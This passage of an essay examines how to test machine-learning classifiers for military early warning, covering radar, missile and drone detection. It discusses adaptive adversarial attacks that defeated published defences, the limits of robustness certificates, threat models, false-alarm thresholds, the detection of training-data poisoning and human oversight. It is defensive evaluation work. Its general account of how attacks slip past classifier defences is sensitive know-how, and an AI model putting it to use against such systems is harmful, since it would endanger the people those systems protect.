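Replaying old recordings avoids that problem because real sensors made them. A developer can quickly run a new classifier over ten years of radar data. But the recordings must resemble future conditions, and they become less useful each time developers tune the software to perform better on them. They also can't show what would have happened if the system had behaved differently. Salako and Muhammad describe this difficulty for a monitor that brakes a car. If the car stops safely, nobody knows whether it needed to stop. With radar, if a new classifier would have pointed the antenna somewhere else, the old recording doesn't contain the echoes the radar would have received.

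Testing components separately saves the most time but depends on the strongest assumption. Showing directly that a warning system misjudges fewer than one harmless event in a million takes three million events, or 3,000 years at a thousand events a year. Showing that each of two sensors misjudges fewer than one in a thousand takes only 3,000 events. Multiplying the two rates gives one in a million, but this is valid only if the sensors never fail for the same reason. If even a small share of their failures have a common cause, the true rate is far higher.

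### An opponent doesn't choose at random

Even 3,000 years of perfect data would leave the problem of deliberate errors. Let q(x) be the probability that the input x occurs naturally, and let e(x) be 1 if the classifier gets x wrong and 0 otherwise. Operation and testing estimate the average

E = Σ q(x)·e(x).

An opponent who can produce an input that the system gets wrong doesn't have to wait for it to occur by chance, so the system's average error rate can be one in a million while the opponent succeeds every time.

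*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) explains why testers can measure the error rate by sampling attacks as well as ordinary events only if the attacker moves first. If the method of attack doesn't depend on the defender's model, it produces a fixed population of inputs that the defender can sample, train on and use to measure the error rate. If the attacker designs the attack after studying the model, there is no fixed population to sample, and every change to the model can change the attack.

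Testers need adaptive attacks, designed after the defence is complete and with knowledge of how it works. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends trying many attacks and counting the defence as beaten on an image if any of them succeeds. If two attacks each fool a classifier on 40 percent of images, testing each separately would give 60 percent accuracy. But if the two sets of images don't overlap, accuracy is only 20 percent against an attacker who can use either attack.

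Existing attacks are a poor substitute for attacks designed against the defence being tested, because they target earlier defences. A new defence may stop them without fixing the underlying weakness, for example by disrupting the calculation that finds the harmful change. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) therefore calls resistance to non-adaptive attacks "necessary but not sufficient".

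*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined thirteen defences published at leading machine-learning conferences. Nearly all the developers had tested their own defence with adaptive attacks, which almost nobody did in 2017. The paper's attacks still got around all thirteen and reduced their accuracy to far below the reported figures. Most of the defences added no robustness. The attacks needed no new techniques, so the developers could have found the weaknesses themselves. Twelve of the thirteen teams acknowledged that the attacks worked.

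The researchers chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so the result isn't a failure rate for defences in general. It also concerns digital attacks with full knowledge of the model. It is still strong evidence that developers can test their own work honestly and miss serious weaknesses. The researchers also say that no single strategy would have worked on every defence, so nobody can fully automate such testing.

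*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) tested a defence on photographs. A standard set of automated attacks succeeded 52 percent of the time, and an attack adapted to the defence succeeded more than 85 percent of the time. A buyer who relied on the standard set would have expected the defence to stop about half of all attacks, but it stopped the adapted attack less than one time in six.

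### What a mathematical guarantee covers

Some researchers try to escape this contest by proving that no attack within a certain limit can succeed. One popular method, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to an input many times, classifies each noisy copy and outputs the most common label. If that label gets a share p₁ of the votes and the runner-up gets p₂, then, with high statistical confidence, no change smaller than

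r = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

can alter the output. Here σ is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.25 and votes of 99 and 1 percent, r is about 0.58.

The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, with brightness running from 0 to 1. In a 128 by 128 pixel radar image, the guarantee therefore covers a change of about 0.0045 in every pixel at once, but not a single pixel turning from black to white, which is a change of size 1. A real object added to the scene would usually brighten several pixels and so fall outside the guarantee.

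Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that guarantees of this type are also unlikely to cover rotating or shifting an image. They stress that a certificate concerns only whether the label would change, not whether it is right. A classifier that labelled every echo "bird" would receive a perfect certificate and miss every drone. An input that an attacker has already altered can also be certified, so a certificate doesn't show an operator that the data are genuine.

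The researchers consider the absence of a certificate the only reliable information that the method currently gives. A warning system could use that by sending uncertified detections to an analyst. The researchers also answer the objection that partial protection is better than none, arguing that people may hear "guarantee" and neglect other precautions. Guarantees against physically possible changes, such as a range of viewing angles or surface temperatures, would be more useful to a warning system, but they would be only as reliable as the model of the physics.

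### Describing the opponent

An evaluation for early warning should begin with a written threat model that specifies what the opponent wants, knows and can change. Without one, nobody can judge whether a test was too easy. Gilmer and colleagues found that defence papers had mostly studied "abstract, toy games" in which the attacker can make only tiny changes to the input. Real attackers seldom face that limit. People who illegally stream boxing matches, for example, get past copyright software by cropping the picture or filming a television screen, because their viewers tolerate obvious changes.

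The limits on an attack against a warning radar depend on the opponent's aim. A drone that an opponent wants to hide must still fly and carry its load, but it can otherwise look like anything the defender ignores. An opponent who wants to cause a false alarm can present any signal. The threat model should also state how much access to the radar system the opponent is assumed to have, and testers should repeat the tests at several levels of access, as DARPA plans to do with vehicles and drones.

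Opponents aren't limited to the attacks listed in a threat model. Testers may examine only those attacks, and a plausible omission can go unnoticed for years. Writing the threat model down at least lets an outsider spot the omission. The document should be secret, however, because an opponent could also use it to learn what the defender hasn't considered.

An adequate evaluation should include both false alarms and misses as goals of the attacker, and testers should record them separately. Salako and Muhammad show that merging them can produce unjustified confidence. In one comparison, a classifier had made two errors. An assessor who ignored the type of error became more confident with each further success, but one who considered it could, in the worst case, justify no confidence at all, however many successes followed. In that worst case, good classifiers make only one kind of error, so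 a single error of the other kind shows that this classifier isn't good. The assessor can avoid this conclusion with evidence that even good classifiers occasionally make both kinds.

Testing for both goals roughly doubles the work, and a classifier that resists one may do badly on the other. Knowing that a classifier scores low on one goal still helps the commander, who can then rely on it only for decisions where that error would do little harm.

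### Detection at a false-alarm rate people can live with

Accuracy and mAP are poor guides to performance at one strict threshold, so testers should fix the false-alarm rate, then measure how many threats the system detects. Reuter, Ohlenbusch and Rollwage (2026) did this for an acoustic drone-detection network in *Improving Acoustic Drone Detection Generalization Through Pretraining and Data Augmentation*. They set its threshold so that it raised false alarms on 1 percent of one-second background clips, and kept that threshold for every other test.

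Their results show why the evaluation method matters. Starting from a network that had already learned general sounds raised a common summary score, the area under the curve of detections against false alarms, only from 0.972 to 0.983, but it cut misses at the fixed threshold from 14 to 8 percent. Detection also fell steeply with distance, as the table shows for their full training method.

| Distance to the drone | Detected from one-second clips | Detected from two-second clips |
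|---|---|---|
| Up to 50 metres | 99% | 98% |
| 50 to 100 metres | 81% | 86% |
| 100 to 150 metres | 52% | 68% |
| 150 to 200 metres | 3% | 13% |

A false-alarm rate of 1 percent amounts to about 36 false one-second alarms an hour, which the researchers say may be too many for a system that alerts an operator every time. Allowing one a day would mean a rate of about 0.001 percent, and demonstrating that at 95 percent confidence would take three days of recordings without a false alarm. Testing a drone-warning system to this standard is therefore practical. However, a stricter threshold detects fewer drones, especially distant ones. A system can recover some of those detections by combining several seconds of sound or checking with another sensor.

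### Bad weather first, then real equipment

The threshold also depends on the background. Reuter and colleagues' network stayed close to its 1 percent false-alarm rate on recordings of road traffic, but raised false alarms on about 14 percent of insect sounds and 17 percent of washing-machine sounds. At the insect rate, a microphone in a summer meadow would produce more than 500 false alarms an hour, even without an adversary.

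Testers should measure natural degradation before they try crafted attacks, because the measurement requires few resources and an opponent can exploit the degradation by waiting for the worst weather. A good result may reassure people too much, however, because resistance to noise is weak evidence of resistance to a crafted attack.

The crafted attacks then need to be tested on real sensors, because an attack that works on a computer can weaken or fail in the field. Field trials are expensive and few, and the defender can't obtain the opponent's newest missile to test. If an attack fails in all 20 flights of a trial, its true success rate could still be as high as about 14 percent, and an opponent might accept those odds. Hardware-in-the-loop tests can fill some of the gap.

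### The whole chain, and its training data

A classifier's error matters only if it reaches someone who acts on it, and later stages can remove errors or add them. Tests should therefore include the tracker, the fusion software, the communication lines and the people. Cullen and colleagues make a similar point about organisations. They say that security comes from rules, software and human operators together, and that researchers seldom study how a certificate or a score would affect the other parts.

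People are hard to test realistically because crews will stay calmer if they know an attack is only an exercise. Unannounced exercises would be more informative but much more dangerous. In November 1979, fighters took off after test data appeared on a live display. An exercise that feeds false attacks to operators must therefore be physically separate from the live system, which will make it feel like an exercise. Testers can reduce this problem by mixing rare simulated threats into long, routine shifts on a separate console, and then measure how often crews question a wrong label.

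The training data need a separate test, since a poisoned model can score perfectly on clean examples. An independent team could corrupt a copy of the data and see whether the developers detect the corruption, either in the data before training or in the finished model. The results would apply only to the kinds of corruption the team planted. They would be of little use in judging the defense against an opponent who staged a misleading missile test, because the recordings would be genuine and there would be no altered file to find. Because the corrupted copy is itself a risk, the team must destroy it and any model trained on it.

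### Who tests, and how often

The thirteen failed defences are the best argument for independent testers. Developers tend to test whether their defence does what they designed it to do, while outsiders have an incentive to prove them wrong. Secrecy makes independent testers scarce, and those available may be incompetent. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* warns that adaptive attacks can contain mistakes, and an attack that fails because of a mistake looks the same as one stopped by a strong defence. A simple check is to give the team an undefended model as well. If they can't fool that one, their failure to fool the defended model is not evidence that the defence works.

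Each software update restarts much of the evaluation. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), test results support a reliability claim only if they come from the same version of the software. Salako and Muhammad likewise limit their results to the period between significant updates or changes of environment. A military that replaces its model every year collects at most one year of operating data on each version. By the 3/T rule, a year without false alarms would still leave a rate of three a year plausible.

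This requirement conflicts with the need to repair a classifier quickly after an attack. A navy that can retrain its sonar software within minutes won't wait three years for proof. Engineers can shorten the wait by testing the new version on old recordings and by running it in the background alongside the old one. They can also count part of the old version's record toward the new one if they have good evidence that the update made nothing worse. They need that evidence because training against one attack can make a network more vulnerable to another. A defender could use the updated model at once for alerts where a mistake would do little harm and keep the tested version for the rest.

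### Something simpler to fall back on

A conventional detector with fixed rules should run alongside the classifier. It might combine a CFAR test with a check that the object's speed and path are physically possible for a missile. Engineers can calculate how it behaves, and because it rarely changes, evidence of its performance can accumulate for decades. Zhao, Salako and colleagues make this case for self-driving cars, where a simple subsystem that can bring the car to a safe stop may not need machine learning. If the conventional part keeps the whole system's error rate low, the learned part can change without invalidating that evidence.

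Gilmer and colleagues raise the main objection, that people and hand-written programs can be fooled too. A good decoy would deceive the fixed rules as easily as the network, and noise jamming works well against CFAR. A fixed-rule detector also raises more false alarms in clutter, which is why engineers wanted a classifier. The fallback protects only against attacks that exploit the network alone, and only if the network cannot delete the fallback's detections.

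### How much weight a classifier can bear

Even a programme that met all these requirements couldn't show how the system would respond to a weapon that nobody outside the opponent's laboratories has seen, or to an attack that the testers failed to imagine. It also couldn't show how crews would behave during a real nuclear attack, for which there are no data.

The length of testing also limits which responses an alarm can justify. The following figures use the invented costs and the attack rate of one per thousand years from the earlier examples, and assume that the system never misses an attack. Starting bomber engines is reasonable if the alarm has at least a 0.01 percent chance of being real, which allows about ten false alarms a year. Roughly four months without a false alarm would demonstrate that rate. Launching missiles requires at least a 99.9 percent chance, which allows about one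 false alarm in a million years, and demonstrating that rate would take three million years without one. In a crisis that made an attack a hundred times likelier, it would still take 30,000 years. Other evidence can shorten these periods, but not enough for any plausible test programme to justify a launch. None of these figures accounts for an opponent who is trying to cause a false alarm.

This is a strong reason to keep learned classifiers advisory in missile warning. An advisory classifier can flag detections, rank them or trigger a minor precaution. It can't cancel a detection made by another method or move an alert to the next stage by itself. The people who decide must also see the sensor data and have time to examine them. If they have only two minutes and a single confidence score, the classifier is no longer advisory in practice. AI Frontiers notes that leaders in a crisis tend to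 fix on the first ideas they hear, so the order in which they see the classifier's label and the radar data may matter.

Where nobody has time to check the classifier's output, it is safer to leave the classifier out of the warning decision and use it elsewhere, for example to sort recordings afterwards or help plan maintenance. Without it, though, an overloaded crew may miss a real launch that it would have flagged. A government would have to compare that risk with the risk of a convincing false alarm, and it has little data on either.

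The case for restricting classifiers is much weaker for small drones. They arrive often, so a defender can measure false alarms and missed drones within days or weeks, retrain the classifier, and measure again. A false alarm may take only a few minutes of a soldier's time. A classifier with a good record could be allowed to alert crews directly, but letting it fire without a person's approval would require far more evidence wherever friendly aircraft might be flying.
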